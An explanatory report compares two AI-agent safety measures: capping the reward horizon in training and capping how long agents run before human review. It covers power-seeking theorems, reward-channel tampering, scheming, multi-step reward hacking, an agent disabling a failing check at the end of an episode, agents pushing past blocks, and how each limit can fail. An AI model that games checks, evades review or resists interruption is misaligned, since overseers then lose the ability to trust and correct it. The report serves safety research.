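# Limiting how far ahead AI agents are rewarded in training and how long they run unsupervised

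## The two limits and the terms needed to compare them

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps. The model issues a command, receives the result, and issues the next command. Two safety measures for such agents are both described as "capping the horizon". In training, the developer limits how long after an action its consequences can still change the reward for that action. In use, the operator limits how long the agent works before a person has to look at what it has done.

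Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, contains an example that illustrates the motive for limiting how far ahead agents are rewarded. Suppose that no seizure of power by AI systems could succeed in under six months. A model that seeks only the reward it can get within a shorter stretch of training then has no incentive to start one. Limiting how long agents run unsupervised, like supervision generally, is meant to give errors and misconduct less time to build up before somebody sees them. The two limits act on different things, so an agent can be under a tight limit of one kind and no limit of the other.

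### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and having the results scored. The model takes an action in some situation (its state), the situation changes, and the model acts again. Eventually a program, a person or another model assigns a reward, which is a number for how well things went. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This adjustment is called a policy update, because a model's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is the stretch of behaviour after which the training run gives its reward and starts again. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run.

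What counts as an action depends on the training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on how to divide reward among actions, describes two cases. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems, it writes a single response, and each token (a word or fragment of a word) is an action. The response runs from about 500 tokens for easy problems to more than 30,000 for hard ones. When a model learns to work as an agent, each action is a whole response, and the environment then returns something such as a test result or a web page. A full trajectory consists of ten to more than a hundred of these exchanges. In one reported set-up for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 exchanges and 131,000 tokens.

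Agent training usually gives one outcome reward, at the end of the episode, based on whether the task succeeded. Methods that assign credit to whole episodes treat every action in an episode alike. In Zhang's example, one wrong command at the third exchange receives the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. An agent's first action can therefore earn credit for something that happened a hundred exchanges later. Unless the developer prevents this, the reward horizon is as long as the episode.

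There is a standard formula for what this kind of training favours. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a short-sighted training method, set it out in a form that makes the horizon visible. Number the steps of an episode from the action in question, so that r₀ is the reward for that action itself and rₙ is the reward at the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

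r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Everything after r₀ is the future. A developer can shrink it by lowering γ or by ending the episode sooner, which lowers n. At the extreme, with γ at 0 or with episodes of a single step, only r₀ is left, and the training is then fully myopic: it favours whatever action scores best at once, whatever happens next.

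### A trained model in a loop

The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. He settled on one in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any operation the model can trigger in the surrounding software, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search.

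Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

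Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. On the first pass, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. On the second, it requests the two relevant files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it writes a closing message and the loop ends. A cap of two passes would have stopped the run before the edit. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model produces a message without a tool call, which can take a long time for an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

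Products define "turn" differently, so anyone who writes a cap in turns should check the definition. Anthropic's toolkit counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so the repair above took four. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which would make the same repair a single turn. "Step" is a safer term. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the model could take into account in its next action. In the test-repair example, each pass with a tool call is one step.

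In ordinary deployment, nobody assigns rewards and the model's weights don't change. Only the prompt changes from one step to the next, growing with every tool result. When it nears the maximum length the model can take in, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the run. Nothing in the loop marks the point at which an episode would have ended in training.

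### Defining the limits

A reward-horizon limit caps how long after an action its consequences can still affect the reward credited to it in training. A developer can impose one by discounting future rewards, using short episodes, or rewarding single steps.

A reward-horizon limit works only to the extent that it shortens the span of consequences that training actually pressures the model to care about. What a developer calls an episode may be a poor guide to that span. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of Carlsmith's report, calls the span the "incentivized episode" and distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", a natural unit such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. If a training run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, its incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the weights could have responded to anything later. It may be much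 shorter. Whether it matches the unit the developer had in mind depends on the details of the training process, and Carlsmith recommends both examining those details closely and running experiments.

The definition covers the pressure that training applies, but not the goals a model ends up with. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn to want gold coins within ten minutes, or it could learn to want them over all time, since the second goal might score just as well in every ten-minute window. Training would never have penalised the model for ignoring what happens after the ten minutes, but it might not have penalised it for caring about that either.

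A run limit is a cap, set in deployment, on how long or how many steps an agent can work before a person must check or renew the run. The point where the run stops for that review is called a checkpoint. Operators can set the limit in minutes, steps or money, and Strands Agents, another toolkit, also allows limits in tokens.

The definition of a run limit includes a person, but the software settings that look most like run limits don't involve one. The step cap in Anthropic's toolkit ends the loop and returns an error code. The same toolkit can resume an earlier session with its full context, including the files read and the actions taken, so an operator's script can catch the error and restart the agent after a brief pause without anyone reviewing its work. The cap becomes a run limit when a person must decide whether to restart the agent.

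### How they come apart

An agent can have a tight reward-horizon limit and effectively no run limit. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 30-minute episodes, so nothing that happens more than 30 minutes after an action affects the credit for that action. A company then sets the agent to work on its software on a Friday evening and leaves it unsupervised until Monday evening. The run lasts 72 hours, or 144 times the length of a training episode.

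The agent also doesn't have to fail after half an hour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that agents with myopic training can still have policies that work over longer periods, just as language models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. How such an agent behaves on the second day has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the length of the training episodes.

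An agent can have a long reward horizon and a tight run limit. Suppose a developer trains an agent on week-long episodes in a simulated warehouse, where an order placed on Monday could be rewarded for the state of the shelves on Sunday. The operator who deploys it stops it every ten minutes and reviews what it has done before letting it continue, so the run limit is about a thousandth of the training episode. The stops limit how much the agent can do between reviews, but they don't remove what it learned from week-long episodes. A move that makes sense only as preparation for Sunday can look like an ordinary order in a ten-minute record.

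### METR's task time horizon

A third quantity, the 50% task time horizon, is better known than either limit. A model's 50% task time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

To find it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports a figure of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

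That figure does not mean that the agent worked for almost five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts current results, says that "time horizon" does not mean the length of time agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The page also explains that a long run need not involve a long task, since METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a modest task time horizon could spend days working through them.

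Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours alongside these figures but cautions that the two are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate measures task difficulty and comes from tests without human interaction or real consequences. Observed running times also differ from run limits, which set the point at which an agent must stop.

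METR's chart does not show how long an agent can safely run. METR cautions that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean one can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons also vary by subject, and were 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software. Since May 2026 METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the strongest models' horizons are uncertain even as a measure of difficulty. The horizon is also not a training setting. METR measures it on finished models, and it does not reveal how long their training episodes were.

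The table sets out the two limits by what each one caps and what it alters.

| | What it caps | Unit | Stage | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-horizon limit | How far after an action its consequences can change the reward credited to it | Steps, or time within the incentivized episode | Training | The model's weights, because it alters the updates that shape them |
| Run limit | How long or how many steps the agent works before a person must check or renew the run | Minutes or hours, steps, tokens, money | Deployment | Only the model's circumstances; the weights stay the same |

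## Deciding which risk the limit should reduce

Suppose a coding agent deletes files that its user had told it to leave alone. If the agent learned in training that clearing space early leads to more reward later in the task, a shorter reward horizon might have prevented the deletion. If the software running the agent dropped the user's instruction from the prompt six hours into the run, stopping the run sooner would have helped, but retraining the model would not. Anyone choosing a limit therefore has to identify the harm and its cause first.

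Depending on the risk, a limit may address the cause by making the harmful behaviour less likely, only cap the damage by giving the behaviour less time to do harm, or do neither.

### Why far-sighted agents might seek power

An agent that maximises reward over a long period usually collects more if it keeps running and has more resources. This holds for very different rewards, so such an agent has a reason to gather resources and resist interruption even if its developers never rewarded either. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps.

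In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems. They work with finite Markov decision processes, which model a world as a fixed list of states with a set of actions available in each. In their main example, an agent at a junction can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. The right room has two states in which the agent can stay for ever, while the left room has only one.

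The theorems concern what most reward functions favour. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, it does better in at least as many of the possible shuffles of those rewards among the states as it does worse. By this test, going right tends to beat going left, and either tends to beat shutdown, because each option contains a copy of everything offered by the option it beats.

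Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average is taken over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A resting state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such random numbers.

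Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor γ, but only in environments that meet strict symmetry conditions. Their result on avoiding shutdown covers many more environments, including Pac-Man, but they prove it only for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm other agents.

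A short calculation on their example shows what lowering γ does. Give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose only between shutdown and the right-hand room. Shutdown pays the same reward, S, at every later step. Going right pays the doorway's reward, D, once and then pays M, the better of the two resting states' rewards, at every step after that. With both totals multiplied by 1 − γ, going right is better when

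(1 − γ)D + γM > S

S is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that this holds equals the average of the left-hand side. D averages 1/2 and M averages 2/3, so the probability is 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0, the room and shutdown are equally likely to be the better choice. As γ approaches 1, the probability that the room is better rises toward 2/3.

With 99 resting states behind the door, the room's chance would be 50% at γ = 0, 94% at γ = 0.9 and close to 99% as γ approaches 1. A discount factor of 0.9 lowers the chance only slightly because the extra options are two steps away. A reward-horizon limit weakens this incentive only if the horizon is short compared with the time the agent needs to profit from what it gains.

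### Interfering with the reward itself

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from what an agent can learn about its goal. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, explains the thought experiment behind it in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and software passes the number to a learning agent as its reward.

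The agent could conclude that its task is to improve the world, or that its task is to raise the number it receives. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second conclusion. An agent that takes it seriously has a reason to test it, for example by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has a reason to take control of the camera.

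In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explains that once the agent has set its reward to the maximum, its main remaining incentive would be to make interruption less likely. Cohen adds that the probability of interruption never reaches zero, and spending more energy can always reduce it further. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

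That conclusion needs strong assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six, for an agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he describes an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. The agent also doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would be worthwhile, and it can experiment with its inputs without losing much. A successful takeover must also be possible.

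A reward-horizon limit removes the long-term planning. Cohen's proposal, Boxed Myopic AI, places the agent in a sealed room with a person and has it maximise only the reward of the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its actions would affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. The drawback is that such an agent can't interact quickly with the economy.

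The sealed room matters as much as the short episode. Without the room, an agent that could reach its reward channel within the episode would still have a reason to do so. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith warns that models that seek only the reward for the current episode may still attempt escape or takeover to get it, especially if the episode is long. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as a remedy but also have concerns about it. In a 2024 proposal in *Science*, Cohen later also argued for regulating advanced agents that plan over the long term.

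### Where the argument may fail for language models

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the agent maximises reward. Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking paper, later disputed that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In his example, such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. Turner expects deep reinforcement learning to produce a different kind of agent, because reward changes the model's weights and need not become the model's goal.

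He limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. This family includes PPO, which developers have often used on language models. A commenter on Cohen's essay similarly objected that an agent can work out exactly where its reward comes from and still not pursue it.

The published replies focus on other kinds of system. In the comments on Turner's later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one reader pointed out that tree search, which AlphaGo used to look ahead through possible moves, maximises reward directly. The reader expects AI to develop in that direction. Turner agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, maximises reward, but he didn't accept that this counts as having produced a reward-maximising architecture.

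This dispute affects how far to trust predictions of takeover, but there is still reason to limit the reward horizon. Suppose an agent scores better in long episodes when it collects spare passwords early on. Training will strengthen that habit whether or not the model cares about reward. If the passwords become useful only after the limit, that usefulness no longer strengthens the habit.

In an interview from around 2024, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that language models are technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and that their strength comes from imitating human text. The agent training that Zhang surveys, with trajectories of a hundred exchanges or more, brings models closer to the kind of learner Cohen's argument describes.

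Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. The same could be true of an artificial agent.

He also has three objections to the theorems:

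- They concern avoiding shutdown, whereas the catastrophic conclusion requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity.
- A designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same theorems, most reward functions would then favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.
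- An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do under shuffled values reveals little about that.

Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that designers try to specify good rewards, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad adds that language models' moral understanding makes them less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model can answer such a question well and still behave differently after training that rewards results over hundreds of steps.

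*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney models an agent that cares about final outcomes instead of discounted rewards, and finds that power is still useful for most goals. However, many choices can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

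Tarsney's version has no discount factor. If a model has goals that concern distant outcomes after training, his argument applies to it however short its training episodes were. A long reward horizon is best treated as raising the risk from capable agents, and a short one as only a partial safeguard.

### From each risk to a limit

The case for a reward-horizon limit is clearest for multi-step reward hacking. A coding assistant might first write tests that are too simple and then write poor code that passes them. Ordinary training credits the first step with the reward for the second, and a limit that separates the two steps removes that credit. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA prevented multi-step hacks in their test environments, as the section on judging each step describes. The limit doesn't help if the whole hack fits inside a single rewarded step. A run limit doesn't change the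 learned strategy and can only give a reviewer an earlier chance to notice the bad tests.

A reward-horizon limit is less dependable for preventing a model from learning goals that extend beyond its task. It removes one reason a model might learn such goals, but *Open Problems with Myopia* stresses that myopic training is not sufficient for myopic thinking. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways longer-range goals could still appear. For example, a model might adopt the long-term aims of the people it imitates, or training might favour a goal without a time limit because it is simpler. A reward based on an estimate of future consequences could also teach the model to care about those consequences, which is a concern for methods like MONA.

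Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model with long-horizon training would scheme, if it is goal-directed and understands its situation. He thinks training on shorter tasks may reduce that risk, and a later section covers the evidence. A run limit restricts what such a model can do between reviews, but a model hiding its aims would try to look well behaved at each review.

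A run limit is the right choice when the risk is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake but only a 37% chance of completing 100. A reviewer who corrects the work every 20 steps keeps later steps from building on earlier mistakes. A reward-horizon limit doesn't help and could make the problem worse, because training would no longer penalise an early mistake whose harm appears after the limit.

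Agents can also lose instructions during long runs, when software such as Anthropic's summarises the older part of the prompt. Changing the reward horizon doesn't affect the summarising. A run limit can prevent the loss if it stops the agent before the software summarises and the next run starts with the full instructions. A limit in tokens works better than one in minutes, because the amount of text determines when the software summarises.

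Persistence against a block is harder to classify. An agent that meets a denied permission or a network filter may keep looking for a way around it, as in the OpenAI incidents covered in the section on how running-time limits fail. If training taught the agent to prepare elaborate workarounds because they eventually led to success, a reward-horizon limit addresses the cause, but it does nothing about workarounds that are rewarded immediately. A run limit reduces the number of attempts, but an agent may make dozens in ten minutes, so the operator also needs a rule that stops the run at the block. According to the instrumental argument, far-sighted agents also have a reason to avoid interruptions, including the run limit itself.

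When harm goes unnoticed until review, the delay depends on how often the operator reviews the agent's work. A shorter run limit therefore reduces the delay, while changing the reward horizon has no effect on it. With a review every hour, an error that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for half an hour on average and an hour at most, provided the reviewer recognises it. Neither limit can recall an email or restore a deleted database that has no backup, so irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

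Neither limit does much against misuse by the operator. The harmful goal comes from the operator's instructions, and shortening the reward horizon in training doesn't make the agent refuse them. A run limit can bound the damage only if someone independent, such as the company that provides the model, does the checking, because an operator who is also the reviewer can approve the next stretch of work.

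In the table, "theory", "experiment" and "observation" describe the support for each claim about a limit. "Observation" means the documented behaviour of the software.

| Risk | Reward-horizon limit | Run limit |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reward hacking | Acts on the cause if the plan extends past the limit (experiment) | Only bounds the damage (theory) |
| Learned goals that reach past the task | May act on the cause, without removing it reliably (theory) | Only bounds the damage (theory) |
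| Errors that accumulate | Does nothing, and may make them worse (theory) | Acts on the cause if the reviewer corrects the work (theory) |
| Instructions forgotten in long runs | Does nothing (observation) | Acts on the cause if a fresh run starts before the software summarises (observation) |
| Persistence against a block | Acts on the cause only for workarounds that pay off after the limit (theory) | Only bounds the damage (theory) |
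| Harm that nobody notices until review | Does nothing (theory) | Acts on the cause of the delay, but can't undo irreversible harm (theory) |
| Misuse by the operator | Does nothing (theory) | Does nothing if the operator is the reviewer; bounds the damage if an independent party reviews (theory) |

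## Limiting the reward horizon by discounting and short episodes

The discount factor γ and the episode length can each limit the reward horizon, but developers often choose them for reasons unrelated to safety. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends, and that frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations. Anyone who wants to use these settings to limit the horizon has to work out how far ahead each one lets rewards count.

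### How far a discount reaches

In the formula given earlier, a reward k steps after an action has the weight γᵏ. Suppose an action costs 1 now and gains 5 after k steps. If nothing else is at stake, training favours the action when

5γᵏ > 1, which means k < ln 5 / ln(1/γ)

| γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Longest delay at which a gain of 5 repays a cost of 1 |
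|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 15 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 160 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,608 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |

Moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999 looks like a rounding change, but it makes the reach ten times longer.

The delays in the table hold only for a gain of 5. At γ = 0.9, a gain of 5 can't outweigh the initial loss after 50 steps, but a gain of 200 can. Each tenfold increase in the gain extends the longest worthwhile delay by about 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 229 steps at γ = 0.99. At any γ above zero, a large enough gain can therefore make any delay worthwhile. This makes discounting weaker against the most serious risks, because an agent that seized control of its own reward could expect a very large gain.

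Capping the reward lets us measure how soft a cutoff discounting gives. If the reward at each step is at most 1, all the rewards k or more steps away are together worth at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) now. For k = 50 and γ = 0.9, that is about 0.05, so an agent would sacrifice very little now for rewards 50 or more steps away. At γ = 0.99, those rewards could be worth about 60, compared with about 40 for all the rewards before them. A discount factor of 0.99 is therefore too high for a developer who wants consequences to stop mattering after 50 steps.

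### What the end of an episode cuts off

If γ is 1 and the episode ends at step 50, rewards count in full through step 50 and not at all afterward. An action at step 0 that loses 1 and later gains 5 increases the total reward only if the gain arrives by step 50. Even a gain of five million at step 51 would add nothing.

A fixed episode length gives later actions shorter horizons. In a 50-step episode, an action at step 0 can earn credit for 50 steps of consequences, while an action at step 45 can earn credit for only five. The episode length is the longest horizon any action has.

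Ending an episode excludes later penalties as well as later rewards. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent that can either wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping leads into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. In an episode of fixed length, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the trap's penalties would all come after the end. They saw something similar in a simulated one-legged robot trained on 300-step episodes. When the robot's input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have led to a fall had the simulation continued. A coding agent with a 50-step limit could gain in the same way by switching off a failing check at step 49.

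To time a move like this, an agent needs some sense of how much time is left. In the trap problem, an agent that can't tell how many steps remain does best by never jumping. A language-model agent may be able to tell from a step counter in its prompt or the length of its transcript.

A developer could hide the deadline by ending episodes at random. If each step has a 2% chance of being the last, episodes average 50 steps. But an episode then has a 0.98ᵏ chance of reaching a reward k steps away, so on average the random ending works like a discount factor of 0.98. A gain of 5 would outweigh an immediate loss of 1 at delays of up to 79 steps, and a larger gain would do so at longer delays. The limit stays hard only if the developer also sets a fixed maximum length for episodes.

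### Why steps are not hours

Neither the discount nor the episode length measures time. The discount applies once per step, and what counts as a step depends on the training set-up. In the software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, an exchange took about 2,000 tokens on average. If each exchange is a step, a γ of 0.99 lets a gain of 5 outweigh a loss of 1 up to 160 exchanges later, more than twice the length of the average run. If each token is a step, the limit is 160 tokens, less than a tenth of one exchange. Switching between these definitions without changing γ therefore changes the horizon by a factor of about 2,000.

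Steps also differ in how much happens during them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated food wholesaler in which an agent does the buying for 90 days. The agent can make up to 60 tool calls each morning, or 5,400 over the episode, and receives one score, after the last day. Most calls look something up or place an order, but the call that ends the morning moves the business forward by a day. If a developer trained an agent on this score with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the score would keep about 41% of its weight for decisions on the first morning. If the same discount applied to each call instead, and the agent used every call, the score would have practically no weight for those decisions.

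A horizon measured in steps has to be converted to clock time before it can be compared with a risk that takes hours or days to develop, because a single step can span hours. For example, an agent might start a long computation in one step and read the result in the next, however many hours later it finishes.

### What current training of language-model agents uses

Discounting is rare in language model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Agents usually receive only an outcome reward, so when γ is 1, the total reward from any step onward equals the final reward, however far off it is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, also derives this result.

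GRPO, one of the algorithms that dominate current practice, has the model attempt the same task several times. In the version Zhang gives, every token in an attempt is credited with that attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each token in the successful attempts receives +0.75 and each token in the failed ones receives −0.25, however far it is from the end. In most published training, then, only the length of the episode limits the reward horizon in practice. Companies may train their commercial agents differently, but we can't tell from a survey of published methods.

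A language model partly controls how long its training episodes last. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment ends the episode when the agent reaches its goal, fails or runs out of steps. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model ends its own response by producing a special token, so the length depends on the policy being trained. If the model learns to work for longer, the reward horizon for its early actions also gets longer. A developer who relies on episode length as a safety limit needs a maximum that the model can't extend.

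Some methods already limit response length, for reasons such as avoiding wasted computation and accumulated errors. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response longer than a set number of tokens and lowers that number as training proceeds. Another method, DAPO, applies a penalty that grows the further a response runs over its limit. A cut-off like ThinkPrune's is a hard limit, while a penalty on its own is a soft one because the model still gains by running long whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

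Lowering γ is a poor substitute for shorter episodes when the only reward comes at the end. In a run of 64 exchanges with a γ of 0.9 per exchange, the final reward counts for only about 0.1% of its value at the first exchange, so the early exchanges get almost no training. With a γ of 0.99, it counts for 53%, compared with 83% if the run succeeds after 20 exchanges, so the main effect is to favor faster success. Yang and colleagues discuss using a γ below 1 to get shorter outputs. Discounting limits the reward horizon better when rewards arrive during the run, as they do with process-based rewards, which the next section covers.

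### The episode that training actually rewards

The nominal episode is the one set in the settings file. It limits the reward horizon only if it matches what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, which is the span of consequences that affect training.

He illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the agent that acts the next day. If training pushes the agent toward giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if the developer calls each day an episode.

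Carlsmith argues that at least some training algorithms don't favour giving, even though an agent that gives every day ends up with ten times the reward. He describes his own understanding of this point as hazy. In plain policy-gradient training, Monday's reward updates Monday's choice. Giving lowers that reward, so the update makes giving less likely. The gift arrives on Tuesday and raises Tuesday's reward by the same amount whether the agent gives or takes that day, so it doesn't favour either choice.

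Carlsmith thinks this separation may well be the default, but he also shows that it can fail when the unit is badly chosen. As he understands it, ordinary language-model training rewards internal computation at one token that helps predict later tokens, so the incentivized episode is longer than one token. Someone who treated each token prediction as an episode would therefore be wrong to conclude that language models are never under pressure to look further ahead.

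### An early test on simple agents

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already tested a choice of this kind, with smaller stakes than in Carlsmith's example. Their agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a myopic learner should defect, even though it ends up worse off. A learner that comes to cooperate fails the test, because something other than the current reward must be shaping its behaviour.

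REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient algorithm, passed. The agents almost never learned to cooperate.

Population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying, the agents often came to cooperate, even though each learner's own training still used a γ of 0 and the rewards were the same as before.

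Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations and found support for both in control experiments. One is that choosing among learners can reward results over a longer period than each learner's own updates do. When they replaced the copying with an outer training loop that maximised total reward over several steps, cooperation appeared, but it disappeared when the total covered only one step. The other is that an agent's choices are correlated over time. An agent cooperating now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it is collecting the bonus from that earlier choice. Cooperation then appears to increase reward at the moment of comparison, although cooperating now only reduces the agent's current reward.

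Correlation also misled Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With γ at 0 and no selection among learners, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the failure persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers had contrived the start, giving each agent one invented memory of defecting and placing it in a state that followed cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect.

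Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping" as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates leaves the bonus to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation in the population-based runs to nearly the level of plain training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with only ten learners. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

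Swapping did not work in a more lifelike simulation of a news recommender. The recommender can improve its accuracy by better predicting which articles users will click, or by changing who the users are and what they like. Population-based training made both the user base and users' interests shift faster. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping doesn't suit this case because the copies become different from one another, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.

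The REINFORCE result is mildly reassuring for language-model agents. GRPO is also a policy-gradient method that scores complete runs, so it is closer to REINFORCE than to Q-learning. However, the policy in the REINFORCE test had only one adjustable number and no memory. A language model with billions of weights and access to its own earlier notes has many more ways to connect one episode with the next.

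More recent work shows that language models do respond when training deliberately credits them across episodes. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train a model on up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection and starts over with the earlier attempts and reflections in its prompt. An action in the first attempt is credited with the reward from the rest of that attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward from the second and 0.36 times the reward from the third. Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode, but the incentivized episode is all the attempts together.

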